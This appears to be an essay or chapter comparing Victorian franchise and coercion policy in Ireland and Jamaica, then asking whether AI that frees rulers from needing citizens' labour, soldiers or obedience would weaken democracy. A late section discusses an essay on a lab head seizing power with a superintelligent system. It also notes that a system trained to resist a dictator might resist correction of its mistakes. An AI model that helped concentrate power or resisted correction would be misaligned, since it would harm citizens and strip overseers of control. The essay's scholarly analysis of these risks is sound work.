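On 12 March 1866 Gladstone introduced his bill to give more men the vote in England and Wales. The next day the prime minister, Earl Russell, asked the House of Lords to approve a bill that would end the elected assembly of Jamaica. Three weeks earlier, Parliament had let the government imprison suspects in Ireland without trial. The same ministers proposed all three measures, so their general beliefs about representation cannot explain why they treated the three places differently.

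A British government could also use force more easily in Ireland and Jamaica than in England, so the looser claim about supremacy should hold there if it holds anywhere.

### The Irish franchise from 1829 to 1868

Ireland had elected members to the House of Commons since its union with Britain in 1801. In the Irish counties a man could vote if he had a freehold worth forty shillings (£2) a year, and many leases counted as freeholds. Landlords had created large numbers of these voters because they expected to control them. In 1828 the freeholders of County Clare defied their landlords and elected Daniel O'Connell, although the law barred him, as a Catholic, from taking his seat.

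Wellington's government feared civil war if it kept O'Connell out of Parliament. Hansard's *Roman Catholic Relief Bill—and Irish Election Qualification Bill* shows that Robert Peel, then home secretary, introduced two bills together on 10 March 1829. One let Catholics sit in Parliament, and the other raised the Irish county voting qualification to a £10 freehold. According to Barr's *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, the second bill reduced the county electorate from some 216,000 to perhaps 37,000. Parliament therefore took the vote from about five in six Irish county voters three years before the first Reform Act.

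Peel defended this by arguing that many of the voters were illiterate. According to a report of his speech in NCSE, an archive of nineteenth-century periodicals, he told the Commons that 19,205 of the 23,700 freeholders registered in one county since 1823 could not write their names. English freeholders faced no such test and kept the forty-shilling vote. Fear did lead to a concession in 1829, but it mainly benefited Catholics rich enough to stand for Parliament, while the poor voters who had caused the alarm lost the vote.

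The table follows the Irish electorate from then on. Barr supplies the figures up to 1868.

| Year | Main change | County voters afterwards | Borough voters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | County freehold raised from £2 to £10 | About 37,000 | Rules unchanged |
| 1832 | £10 householders in boroughs; some leaseholders in counties | About 60,000 | Nearly 30,000 |
| 1850 | Occupiers rated at £12 in counties and £8 in boroughs | 135,245 | 28,301 |
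| 1868 | Borough threshold lowered to just above £4 | Rules unchanged | 45,625 |
| 1884 | Household suffrage in counties and boroughs | Nearly 740,000 in all | |

After 1832 the Irish counties had one voter for every 116 people, compared with one for every 24 in the counties of England and Wales. Landlords then granted fewer leases, and the Famine of the late 1840s reduced the number of voters further. Russell told the Commons in 1850 that only 250 people had voted at a recent election in County Meath. His Act of that year gave the vote to occupiers, whether or not they had a lease. Barr reports that voters rose from one in 83 of the population to one in 40. His figure of 163,546 voters in 1850 must be the new total, though he describes it as an addition, because Ireland had about 6.5 million people and a fortieth of that is about 163,000.

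The Act roughly doubled the electorate, two years after a failed rising and with little popular demand. It set a £12 threshold for county occupiers, which England did not adopt until 1867. Parliament did not always treat Ireland more harshly than England, though fewer Irish farmers could meet the same threshold because their holdings were smaller.

The next Irish reform was due in 1867, but Disraeli postponed it that June. He blamed "a foreign and external agency", meaning the Fenians, a secret republican society whose rising in March had quickly failed. Barr thinks Disraeli was really worried about a revolt by Irish Conservative members. The armed rising gave ministers a reason or an excuse to delay reform in Ireland, in the same months when peaceful crowds in Hyde Park may have hastened it in England.

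Irish Conservatives feared Catholic influence and separation from Britain. One warned Lord Mayo, the minister in charge of the Irish bill, that Cardinal Cullen, the archbishop of Dublin, would control nearly every seat outside Ulster if the county threshold were also lowered. The warning added that the members elected would then be "the great lever to separate the two countries". The Commons voted 241 to 205 to leave the county franchise unchanged.

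Even so, the new borough voters included Catholics as well as Protestants. Belfast gained 8,753 of the 14,952 new borough voters, many of them Protestant workers. About 4,000 people, mostly members of the Protestant Orange Order, had rallied there for household suffrage. But in Londonderry the new threshold raised the Catholic share of the electorate from 24 to 38 percent. In Newry a Liberal, William Kirk, beat a Conservative viscount by seven votes in 1868. At least 102 of Kirk's 386 supporters were newly enfranchised, as were 83 of his opponent's 379. Without the new voters, Kirk would have lost by at least twelve votes.

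### What the coercion acts allowed

Ireland had an organised police force years before England accepted one. Peel extended it to the counties in 1814, as Cox and colleagues note, when English landowners were still refusing anything similar. Parliament also passed many coercion acts, which gave the government in Dublin powers that ministers lacked in England.

The reformed Parliament passed one of the harshest Irish coercion acts in 1833, its first year. The Act let the lord lieutenant, who headed the Irish government, ban meetings and proclaim a district disturbed. There, the authorities could arrest people outdoors at night, and courts-martial could replace juries for some offences. Earl Grey, still prime minister, justified the Act by citing 9,000 crimes in a year, including 242 homicides. An extract on History Home records that O'Connell had called the plan "brutal, bloody, and unconstitutional".

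Later Acts relied more on imprisonment. In February 1866 Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court decide whether an imprisonment is lawful, so that the government could hold suspected Fenians. An Act of 1881 let the lord lieutenant imprison anyone he reasonably suspected of treason or, in a proclaimed district, of intimidation and certain other crimes. The government used it against the Land League, which organised tenants to resist evictions and refuse high rents. Nearly a thousand people went to prison without trial, including Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the Irish nationalists in the Commons.

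In May 1882 assassins killed the chief secretary for Ireland and his senior official in Phoenix Park, Dublin. Parliament responded with an Act that allowed three judges to try the most serious crimes without a jury, though the government never used that power. The Act also widened powers to search houses, ban meetings and seize newspapers. It was still in force when Parliament passed the third Reform Act.

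### Household suffrage for Ireland

Some Conservatives wanted to leave Ireland out of the 1884 Act, but Parliament gave Irish householders the vote on the same terms as English ones. The Irish electorate more than tripled, from about 230,000 to nearly 740,000. At the 1885 general election Parnell's party won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats, and one in Liverpool. The Liberals, who had passed the Act, won no Irish seats.

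The Liberal government had police, troops and exceptional powers in Ireland, yet it greatly enlarged an electorate there that was likely to oppose it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a government will refuse the vote wherever it can rule by force. It also complicates the threat-of-revolution theory, because the government used coercion and widened the vote at the same time.

Party interest is a poor explanation for the decision, unless the Liberals seriously misjudged Irish voters. A better explanation is that ministers defended the union as a partnership of equals, and found this hard to do while denying Irishmen a right they were granting in England. Barr finds a broad consensus in the 1860s that Ireland must share in any reform made in Britain. Dublin's *Freeman's Journal* warned in 1867 that different rules for the two islands would be "an insulting defiance to Ireland".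 Fear that Ireland would separate could therefore be a reason to extend the vote as well as to withhold it.

The Act was only one cause of Parnell's success. Supporters of home rule, meaning a separate Irish parliament for domestic affairs, had already won about sixty seats in both 1874 and 1880 under the old franchise. The secret ballot had weakened the landlords, and Parnell had built a disciplined party with the help of many priests.

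Parnell's 86 members had influence because neither the Liberals, with 335 seats, nor the Conservatives, with 249, had won a majority in 1885. Gladstone took up home rule within months, but the Commons rejected his bill by thirty votes in June 1886. The following year a Conservative government passed a coercion act with no expiry date. It let two magistrates, sitting without a jury, imprison people for up to six months for offences such as organising a boycott. Most Irish members opposed it, but the rest of the House outvoted them. The vote gave Irishmen a share in choosing the United Kingdom's government, but as a minority they could not control how it ruled Ireland.

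### Jamaica's assembly and its few voters

Jamaica's elected assembly was about two hundred years old. According to Hansard, Russell told the Lords that the voting lists held only about 2,000 names in a population of about 450,000. He counted 13,000 white people, 81,000 of mixed race and about 380,000 black people. These figures add up to more than his total, but on either count fewer than one person in two hundred could vote.

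Jamaica's assembly had more power than the House of Commons in some respects. It could vote to spend money without a request from the Crown, and its members, sitting as commissioners, also collected and spent the taxes. A peer, unnamed in Hansard but almost certainly the third Earl Grey, said that members often failed to make themselves and their friends pay their taxes. Grey was a former colonial secretary and the son of the prime minister whose government passed the first Reform Act.

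Slavery ended in 1834, and the forced "apprenticeship" that replaced it ended in 1838. Land was cheap, so many of the freed people bought small plots and worked on the sugar estates only when they needed cash. By Russell's figures, sugar production had fallen by about two-thirds by 1864. Early in 1865 the assembly passed bills to impose whipping on people who took small amounts of sugar cane, or a new form of apprenticeship if they were under sixteen. The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865* quotes the Anti-Slavery Society's protest that "the whip is the symbol of slavery".

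### Morant Bay

On 7 October 1865 magistrates at Morant Bay, in eastern Jamaica, fined a boy for assault and added much higher court costs. A spectator told him not to pay the costs, and the crowd beat the policemen who tried to arrest the spectator. The magistrates then issued a warrant for Paul Bogle, a local preacher, among others. When police came for him on 10 October, several hundred of his supporters held them for hours.

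Bogle led a crowd to the courthouse the next day. People threw stones, and the volunteer militia opened fire. The crowd then overwhelmed the militia and burned the building. Charles Buxton, a Liberal member who later took up the case, told the Commons that the crowd killed eight civilians and seven volunteers, and that three elderly paupers were said to have died in the ruins. According to Hansard, he argued that the rioters had no plan to massacre white people. Between 100 and 200 English people were on estates in the area, and the rioters killed two people there, both on the first day after the outbreak.

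The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law on 13 October. His forces met almost no resistance but went on killing for weeks. A Royal Commission counted 439 people put to death, at least 600 flogged and 1,000 houses burned, according to a summary on The Victorian Web. The National Archives puts the number of dead at 469. Eyre blamed George William Gordon, a mixed-race member of the assembly who had spoken up for the black poor. Gordon was in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, so Eyre had him arrested and taken by navy ship to Morant Bay. A court-martial convicted him on flimsy evidence, and soldiers hanged him on 23 October.

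Britain's lead at sea, which had been of little use against crowds in English towns, was very useful in Jamaica. Buxton calculated that Eyre had eight warships with 1,135 men and about 1,000 regular soldiers on the island, and that 700 more soldiers soon arrived from Barbados and the Bahamas. Eyre reported that thirty-five soldiers had marched through the heart of the disturbed area unopposed. He also had help from local volunteers and from the Maroons, descendants of escaped slaves, who captured Bogle. But he did not need the consent of most of the population, whereas the government had needed widespread cooperation in London in 1848.

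### Why the assembly abolished itself

The assembly soon passed an Act of Indemnity to protect Eyre and his officers from lawsuits. Before the end of the year it voted to abolish itself. It first proposed replacing itself with a council of Crown nominees and members chosen by wealthy voters, but then left London to decide the new form of government. The British Act of 1866 made Jamaica a Crown Colony, where the governor made laws with an unelected council. The bill would have expired after three years, but the Commons removed the limit.

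Sir John Pakington, a Conservative former colonial secretary, called this a "retrograde step" but supported it. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that Jamaica no longer had the basis for a free assembly. Supporters of the bill who spoke mainly cited debt, corruption and quarrels with governors. In 1853, for example, a dispute stopped tax collection for nearly six months and cost the island £177,000. These complaints were well founded but old. The British government tried to suspend the assembly in 1839, and the planters and their allies in London defeated the attempt. Bad government alone does not explain why the assembly gave up in 1865 what it had fought to keep in 1839.

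Grey thought the assembly was ready "to commit political suicide" because black Jamaicans were slowly acquiring property, and with it the right to vote, and would soon have gained political control. He had been quarrelling with the assembly for decades and was guessing at its motives. But the historian J. A. Froude, who had little sympathy for black voters, gave much the same explanation in *The English in the West Indies or the bow of Ulysses*. According to Froude, the members knew that the assembly could survive only with "the broad admission of the negro vote".

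The economist Christian Dippel tested this idea with data on voters, electoral turnover and public spending in the Caribbean colonies. He concludes that local elites abolished their parliaments before freed slaves could gain irreversible political dominance. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is a convincing concession because it is permanent. That permanence also gives an elite that expects a hostile majority a reason to close the assembly while it still controls it.

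Barbados is a rough check on this, because it also had a large black majority but kept its elected assembly. Planters owned nearly all the land there, so few black people had enough property to vote. If race had been the only consideration, Barbadian planters would have had as much reason to give up their assembly as Jamaica's planters did.

Race still mattered. Colonel Edwards, a Conservative member, told an audience in Leeds that half a million black people had planned to kill 15,000 white men and seize the island. The Royal Commission found no such conspiracy. Grey said black people had no inherent fault that would prevent their improvement, but would be unfit for political power "for many years to come". Like Gladstone in 1864, he asked whether people were fit to vote, but he expected the excluded to prove that they were. None of the peers who debated the bill on 13 March proposed an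 assembly elected by more Jamaicans.

The episode counts against any simple version of the threat-of-revolution theory. Jamaica's frightened elites responded to a rising by killing people and then reducing representation. The episode can still fit the theory if elites can repress unrest easily enough and expect to lose nearly everything by sharing power, and both conditions held there.

### Labour that did not bring the vote

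Jamaica's planters badly needed black workers. Stephen Cave, a Conservative MP with long connections to the island, blamed its decline on a lack of steady labour. In a speech recorded in Hansard, he said the problem was "command of labour" rather than wages. He argued that an employer might afford five shillings a day for six days' work a week, but that paying half that rate for three days' work could ruin him.

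The workers could also withhold their labour, and did whenever their own land gave them a living. The planters looked for ways to need them less or control them more, although on a simple version of the claim about dependence, the workers should have gained bargaining power. Cave complained that Jamaica's assembly had obstructed the import of contract labourers, so that only 18,569 had come since 1843, compared with 313,538 to Mauritius, a Crown Colony. Grey thought the government should have made land expensive enough after emancipation to force freed people to work for wages. He pointed to Barbados, where "they must work or starve".

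An assembly elected by smallholders would probably not have voted for such policies, so the planters' need for labour was a reason to keep the workers from voting. This shows that people whose labour is needed may be coerced instead of given rights, though it does not refute the claim about dependence.

A defender of the claim could add that Jamaica's planters depended on black labour but had few soldiers, while the British government had the soldiers and could buy its sugar elsewhere. This separation between needing the workers and supplying the force probably made repression easier, but it cannot explain the Irish case. Irishmen made up about two-fifths of the British army in 1830, a year after Parliament had taken the vote from most of the Irish county electorate.

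### The dispute over Governor Eyre

The Royal Commission praised Eyre for acting promptly at the start. It also found, in the conclusions reprinted by the West Coast Times, that he had kept martial law in force too long, that the death penalty was "unnecessarily frequent" and that burning the houses was "wanton and cruel". The Liberal government removed him from office but did not prosecute him.

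Mill and Bright joined a committee that sought to have Eyre tried for murder. Connexions' *Morant Bay rebellion* also lists Charles Darwin and Herbert Spencer as members. Thomas Carlyle, Charles Dickens and John Ruskin supported a rival committee in his defence. Two attempts to bring him to trial for murder failed. In 1870 the courts also blocked a civil claim by accepting the indemnity that the Jamaican assembly had passed, as Executed Today explains. The government paid Eyre's legal costs and gave him a pension.

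Buxton brought his motion on the killings to the Commons on 31 July 1866, eight days after the Reform League's crowd broke down the railings of Hyde Park. He asked the House to condemn the excessive punishments, compensate the victims and punish grave offences by officers. Ministers promised to look into it, but according to Hansard he was still asking in March 1867 what they had done. Public opinion in Britain could embarrass a governor and perhaps deter the next one, but the dispute was mainly about whether the law bound the governor, and a victory for his critics would not have given any Jamaican the vote.

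Jamaica regained elected representatives in 1884, the year of the third Reform Act. Nine of them sat on the governor's council with officials and his nominees. They could often block spending, but the governor could override them on matters he declared of paramount importance. Property and tax qualifications still excluded most black Jamaicans from voting, and universal suffrage did not come until 1944.

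### Minorities at Westminster and majorities at home

In both places, British politicians were most willing to extend the vote where the new voters could not take control. Irish MPs would always be outnumbered in the House of Commons, and Parliament gave Irish householders the vote in 1884 despite the risk that they would elect nationalists. When Irish nationalists sought a parliament in which those householders' representatives would be the majority, Westminster refused in 1886 and 1893. In Jamaica, the planters and the British government abolished the existing assembly when Black Jamaicans were close to becoming a majority of its voters.

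Britain, however, allowed white settlers both the vote and control over their governments. It accepted ministries responsible to elected assemblies in Canada in 1848 and in most of the Australian colonies during the 1850s. South Australia gave all men the vote in 1856, almost thirty years before farm labourers in England could vote. In 1854 Parliament was prepared to let the Canadian legislature make its upper house elective, according to a report in Dickens Journals Online.

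Fear of separation alone cannot explain this difference, since Canada had seen armed rebellions in 1837 and 1838 and bordered the United States. Ministers concluded that self-government was the best way to keep Canada. They concluded the opposite about Ireland, which was close enough to Britain for a hostile power to use as a base and had a Protestant minority that strongly opposed home rule. A large Catholic population did not always rule out self-government, since many of Canada's settlers were French Catholics.

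The cost of coercion probably mattered more in Canada than in Jamaica. Holding down a large, armed and distant settler population would have required many troops, and ministers wanted to bring troops home. Race mattered too, since the British government trusted white settlers to govern themselves and often to govern other people. In New Zealand, where settlers had been fighting Māori for land, the colonial parliament gave all Māori men the vote in 1867 but only four seats, far fewer than their share of the population warranted.

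## Whether each explanation holds when citizens' cooperation is not needed

Britain could rule Jamaica without the consent of most Jamaicans, but it still needed workers to cut the cane and soldiers to obey Eyre's orders. No government of the period could do without people, so the British record cannot show directly what happens to the vote when rulers need nobody. We can instead take each explanation of why Britain widened the vote, suppose rulers no longer needed people's labour, taxes, military service or obedience, and consider whether the vote would still widen.

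### How AI could end the dependence

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners of capital have always needed workers, which gave them reason to pay for schools and hospitals and to keep the peace. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a blacksmith to shoe his horses. An owner with human-level AI and capable robots could produce food, buildings and entertainment without workers. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, and people moved to work that needed intelligence. If machines can do that work too, people may have no other work to move to. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

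*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about why democracies arose and why they last, gives more attention to soldiers and police. Rulers who wanted mass armies had to offer the men something in return, and autonomous weapons would remove that need. Surveillance would make protest easier to detect and stop. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers might come to see only disadvantages in letting people vote.

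Carvalho accepts Acemoglu and Robinson's view that European elites shared power to prevent unrest, so in his account democracy loses one of its main supports when the threat of revolt weakens. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what frightened British ministers, because the reformers of 1832 and 1867 relied on crowds, petitions and the threat of a run on the banks.

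### How far it has gone by 2026

Governments in 2026 still depend heavily on their people, but AI is improving quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI could go from doing a day's work unaided to doing a year's work in eight doublings, or less than five years. The paper describes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution as plausible, but notes that it has not happened yet. Robots may also be scarce at first, which would favour manual workers for a time. Electricians and drivers could then still strike effectively after programmers no longer could.

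Nobody can say with much confidence which jobs AI will eliminate. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares current models of how vulnerable occupations are and finds that their forecasts differ widely. It is clearer that AI's need for computing power has concentrated ownership of capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators.

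Workers' share of income began to fall long before today's AI. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, puts the American share at about 64 percent of national income in the postwar decades and 58 percent later. Governments also draw on workers' income, since rich countries typically raise around half of their revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages.

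Armies still need people too. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the number of soldiers a government needs, but not to replace them all in the near term. Policing may have changed most. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases help quell it. Officers still have to make arrests, but the systems let fewer officers watch more people.

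Boix distinguishes full automation from a stage at which machines replace everyone except the most highly skilled. That stage would be more like Britain in 1832 than like a world in which rulers need nobody. A government could offer the vote, or just money, to the people it needed and leave out the rest.

### Fear of unrest when a revolt cannot succeed

In the earlier example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is worth 10 to the poor and a revolution is worth 5. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one period in ten, the elite can offer them transfers worth at most 1.9. In the table, the value of a revolution is lower and the other figures stay the same.

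| Value of a revolution to the poor | What the elite has to concede |
|---|---|
| 5 | The vote, at least some of the time |
| 1.5 | A transfer of about 0.8 whenever revolt is possible |
| 0.5 | A transfer of about 0.3 whenever revolt is possible |
| 0 | Nothing |

As the value of a revolution falls, the elite stops needing to offer the vote well before it stops needing to offer anything at all. Once a revolution is worth less than 1.9, occasional payments are enough to prevent one. A government might therefore lose this reason to let its people vote while it was still paying them a basic income.

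AI would not necessarily reduce the value of a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that revolt is more attractive in an unequal society, because there is more to seize, and they assume that it always succeeds. Suppose AI increases the prize tenfold, to 50, but cuts the chance of success to 1 percent. An attempt is then worth 0.5, even before the rebels count what they would suffer if they failed. The chance of success matters most, and AI could raise or lower it. Von Knebel notes a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. That might restore the threat of revolution, although terrorists could also get the weapons.

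The theory also implies that people who still have some power but expect to lose it should refuse a one-time transfer and insist on something lasting, such as the vote or constitutional rights to income. In *Crisis without Collapse*, the elite redistributes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolt, so redistribution falls as the threat falls. If the poor can threaten revolt now but never again, a transfer gives them income today and nothing afterwards. Lasting rights help them only if the elite cannot take those rights back later, when nobody can resist.

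### An elite of one in a hundred

Lizzeri and Persico's explanation does not depend on a threat from below, so it might seem more likely to hold when citizens' cooperation is not needed. In their example, half the people can vote, and the government can spend £1 a head either on clean water or on favours to voters. Existing voters gain from widening the vote if the water is worth between £2 and £4 to each person.

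We can repeat the steps for any electorate of half the population or less. Let e be the share of people who can vote, and let the public good be worth £G to each person. If the government divides the whole budget among the voters, each receives £1/e on average, so they prefer the public good only if G is more than 1/e. A party can defeat an offer of the public good by paying slightly more than £G to half the voters. It can afford this if G is less than 2/e. Above that level, the voters get the public good without any reform. They therefore gain from reform only if

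1/e < G < 2/e.

A small elite that can keep the whole budget for itself has very little reason to share it. If one person in a hundred can vote, a public good that costs £1 a head must be worth between £100 and £200 to each person before those voters will fund it. This holds whether the money comes from workers or from machines, because the size of the budget is the same.

These limits are too strict to apply literally. About 6 percent of British adults could vote in 1831, so sanitation would have had to be worth at least seventeen times its cost. The threshold is lower in Lizzeri and Persico's full model, where favours go only to swing voters. The example still shows that the incentive weakens as the elite shrinks.

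The elite might also care less about the public goods themselves. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrialists may have supported reform later in the century because they wanted the state to educate their workers. Owners without workers would not have this reason. Carvalho adds that a rich group could produce for itself much of what the state now provides for everyone, including medical research, although infectious disease would be harder for the group to escape.

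*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) reaches a similar result about property rights. In its model, elites extend rights more readily when other people's investment is productive. They do so less readily when more of the wealth exists without anyone's effort, because there is more to steal. Machine output that needs no human effort would resemble such wealth.

### Parties that still want votes

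A politician who expects new voters to support him wants their votes even if their labour is not needed. Of the selfish motives for reform, seeking votes depends least on citizens' labour.

But it would not always favour the same people. In the earlier model of landlords and capitalists, the capitalists give industrial workers the vote because the workers also support public spending on industry. If machines did the work, that spending would no longer raise wages, so the workers would prefer cash and the capitalists would have no reason to ally with them. A party would have to find voters who agreed with it about something else, such as religion, nationality or the right level of public payments.

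The motive also requires the loser of an election to give up office. Boix argues that people accept elections when they expect to do better under them, even allowing for defeats, than by supporting an authoritarian government. AI could weaken that support for elections by increasing inequality, which would give the rich more to fear from a majority that sets taxes, and by improving surveillance, which would make it easier to exclude people. But if growth made the rich much richer, each pound of tax would matter less to them. Boix expects elections in advanced democracies to push politicians to deal with the problems AI causes, and is more worried about poorer countries with weak democratic institutions.

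That second effect may favour payments more than votes. A very rich elite might happily give everyone a comfortable income if doing so cost a hundredth of its wealth, but it might be less willing to give them the vote, which would let them decide whether that share was enough.

Elections could also continue while politicians responded less to what voters wanted. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need a majority's approval but can pay to change public opinion, which AI makes cheaper. A single elite has an incentive to divide the public. Two competing elites may increase or reduce division, and sometimes try to unite the public to shut out future rivals. A party with such tools could change existing voters' opinions instead of extending the vote to new ones. How far this would go depends on how easily people can be persuaded, which the model assumes rather than measures.

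Rival groups within an elite have often used elections to settle which of them would govern. Carvalho worries that they might stop needing elections for that purpose if AI gave them a common interest in protecting the same few companies. Spain's two main parties similarly stopped relying on elections to decide who governed when they agreed to take turns in office.

### Fewer soldiers and different taxpayers

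In the earlier example of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, lasting benefits for soldiers cost the rich 20 out of an income of 100. The rich would keep a promise of money only if defeat would take more than about 72 percent of their income, but they would keep a promise to grant the vote if defeat would take more than 38 percent.

Suppose machines now do nine-tenths of the fighting, so the benefits cost only 2. Keeping the bargain leaves the rich with 98 a year, or 980 in all. Breaking it in settled peace is still worth 1,000 − 279L, where L is the share of their income they would lose in a defeat. They will keep a promise of money if L is above about 0.07. They need to offer the vote only when L is between roughly 0.04 and 0.07. If machines do all the fighting, the rich need to offer nothing, however dangerous the enemy is.

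The case for giving soldiers the vote could fail even while the army still employed many people, because the government could keep its promises to a small professional force at little cost.

Taxes are different, because a government always needs resources from someone. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need support. The government would then have to get its money from the AI companies, which could demand a say in how it was spent. The theory that compares a vote to a share in a company predicts this, because it holds that control goes to those who supply the money, who would now be the AI companies instead of the public.

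It is less clear whether the government could collect the money. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth may be tied to one place, like an oil field, so that its owners could not escape a heavy tax and would resist democracy more fiercely. Carvalho worries that AI companies could move their profits to tax havens. He also imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family would buy and sell very little, so the government would have few transactions to tax. If owners could avoid tax, they would have less reason to fear voters, but voters would also gain less from controlling the government.

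### Belief without enforcement

Mill's argument that a state owes a vote to anyone it can compel would still hold if the state needed nobody's work, but other parts of Victorian liberalism would be less convincing.

If most people lived on payments from the state, Mill's rule that people on parish relief should not vote would exclude most of the country. The liberal test of capacity also valued independence, which is hard for people to claim when the government supplies their whole income. The later belief that each person has an equal right to vote would hold up much better under automation than Gladstone's and Mill's beliefs about who was fit to vote.

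Carvalho thinks the powerful probably would not act on that belief, because an elite that no longer employed or even met ordinary people would lose its sympathy for them. Britain's long campaign against the slave trade is some evidence against this, but politicians wanted the votes of the Dissenters who led it. *Why do elites extend property rights* offers a narrower reason for hope. In its model, rulers extend rights more easily when they care about people of their own group and that group is a majority, so minorities would have less protection.

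If only a ruler's beliefs protected citizens, they would have no way to respond when he changed his mind or died and left power to someone with other views. Machines might refuse unlawful orders in place of soldiers and officials. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, considers a system trained to protect civil liberties no matter who gives it orders. But the people who train it would have to accept this limit on themselves before they had the power to refuse it. They would also have to get the design right, since a system that resists a dictator's attempts to change it may also resist anyone's attempt to correct a mistake.

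### Staff and customers

So far these tests have assumed that rulers could do without citizens' cooperation. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes the strongest version of that case. It argues that if the head of a government laboratory controlled a superintelligent system and decided to seize power, neither the president nor Congress could stop him, because the system could defeat the army.

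A reader commenting on the essay replies that a man trying to take over would still need other people. Overwhelming military strength did not give the United States stable control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Colleagues might leak the plan, sabotage it or leave, and data centres need power and staff from the surrounding country. This is a good reply to the idea that one man could take over quickly, while he still worked among other people and relied on ordinary suppliers.

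It is weaker as a reason to think that everyone would keep the vote. Ministers in 1848 needed only the help of some people, such as railway managers and special constables, to refuse the Chartists' demands. A ruler who depended on 10,000 engineers in a country of 50 million could pay them very well and ignore everyone else. The engineers might refuse out of loyalty to their families and neighbours, but soldiers with the same ties have often obeyed. For example, Irishmen made up a large part of the British army when Parliament took the vote from most Irish county voters.

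Owners may also need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy goods in order of need, starting with the most basic. Each modern industry has one owner, and the owners together decide policy. AI replaces all their skilled staff, so the middle class disappears. Owners who make basic goods save money, but owners who make less necessary goods may have no customers who can afford them.

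A small example shows the conflict. Every worker earns 10 from unskilled work, and each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without redistribution, each worker buys the first ten goods, and total profits are 5 per worker. The owner who makes the twelfth good sells nothing, so he wants the government to tax profits at one-third and pay the proceeds to workers. Each worker would then receive 2 more and buy twelve goods, but total profits after tax would fall to 4 per worker. The owners of the first ten goods already sold to everyone, so they would lose a third of their profits.

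If the owner of the twelfth good decides policy, workers get the payments. If owners compete by offering money to politicians, the makers of basic goods outbid the owner of the twelfth good, and redistribution falls to zero. Saint-Paul also finds that some owners may try to block AI to keep a middle class of customers. They are more likely to succeed if owners value staying in business for its own sake as well as for profit.

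Even in the hopeful version, workers get money because it suits a particular owner, and they have no say in the decision. The model also assumes that they still earn something from unskilled work. If that income fell to zero, owners would have no sales, and so no profits to fund the payments. Owners who could make what they wanted directly, as Carvalho imagines, would not need the sales in any case.

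### Keeping a vote that people already have

Most adults in democracies can already vote, so rulers who wanted to exclude them would have to take the vote away, not just decline to extend it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that this cannot happen. They admit in a footnote that coups occur, but argue that excluding people again is relatively difficult once they can vote and have formed parties. But in 1850 the French Assembly took the vote from 3 million men who had held it for only two years.

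In the earlier example, suppose the elite would lose something by abolishing the vote, perhaps through strikes, court rulings, officials who refuse to carry out the order, or a party that organises resistance. Suppose too that the elite loses whatever the poor gain from the vote, which is 10 in all. If the poor would gain nothing from a revolution, the elite will not have to give them anything after abolishing the vote. It will therefore abolish the vote whenever it would lose less than 10 by doing so.

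Nearly all of these are forms of cooperation. An entrenched constitution is hard to amend, but it restrains a ruler only if judges apply it and armed officers obey the judges. Law could therefore protect the vote long after the state had stopped needing most people's labour and taxes, but not for long once it no longer needed anyone's obedience.

Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial test. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse", the idea that AI could make whole economies resemble those that depend on natural resources, where governments tend to be less democratic. Norway, the obvious exception, had given all men and women the vote more than fifty years before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained a democracy. This suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before the oil. But Norway still taxed its people and needed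 them to work, so its institutions never had to survive in a state that did not need its citizens' cooperation.

Evidence from Britain suggests that gaining the vote can lead people to defend it. In *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2025) counted the petitions that different places sent to Parliament after the Act of 1832 gave some places more representation and others less. Petitioning increased where people had gained representation, partly because local groups became more active. They conclude that activism and reform reinforced each other and helped put Britain on a lasting path towards democracy.

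Petitioning fell in the places that had lost representation, so the same process could work in reverse, and a government that removed rights gradually might face less resistance at each step. Research that von Knebel cites fits this worry. Economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining but does not help once decline has begun, and only about a fifth of democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

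Habits and parties also have to last while people's lives change. In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), Daron Acemoglu argues that democracy developed around the shared prosperity of the industrial age and needs working-class support. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) reports that the book traces some of democracy's present trouble to computers, which replaced many clerical and factory workers without degrees. American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5 percent a year in the three decades after the Second World War, but by only about 0.5 percent in recent decades. Acemoglu does not think democracy is doomed. He wants politicians to rebuild a coalition around jobs, public services and local self-government, including trade unions.

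AI is a small part of that argument, but the argument raises a danger that the models leave out. The models describe when rulers would stop needing citizens, and they assume that citizens want to keep the vote. If people lose good jobs and elections do nothing to help them, fewer may strike or march to defend elections. Abolishing the vote would then become easier, even while the government still needed their work.
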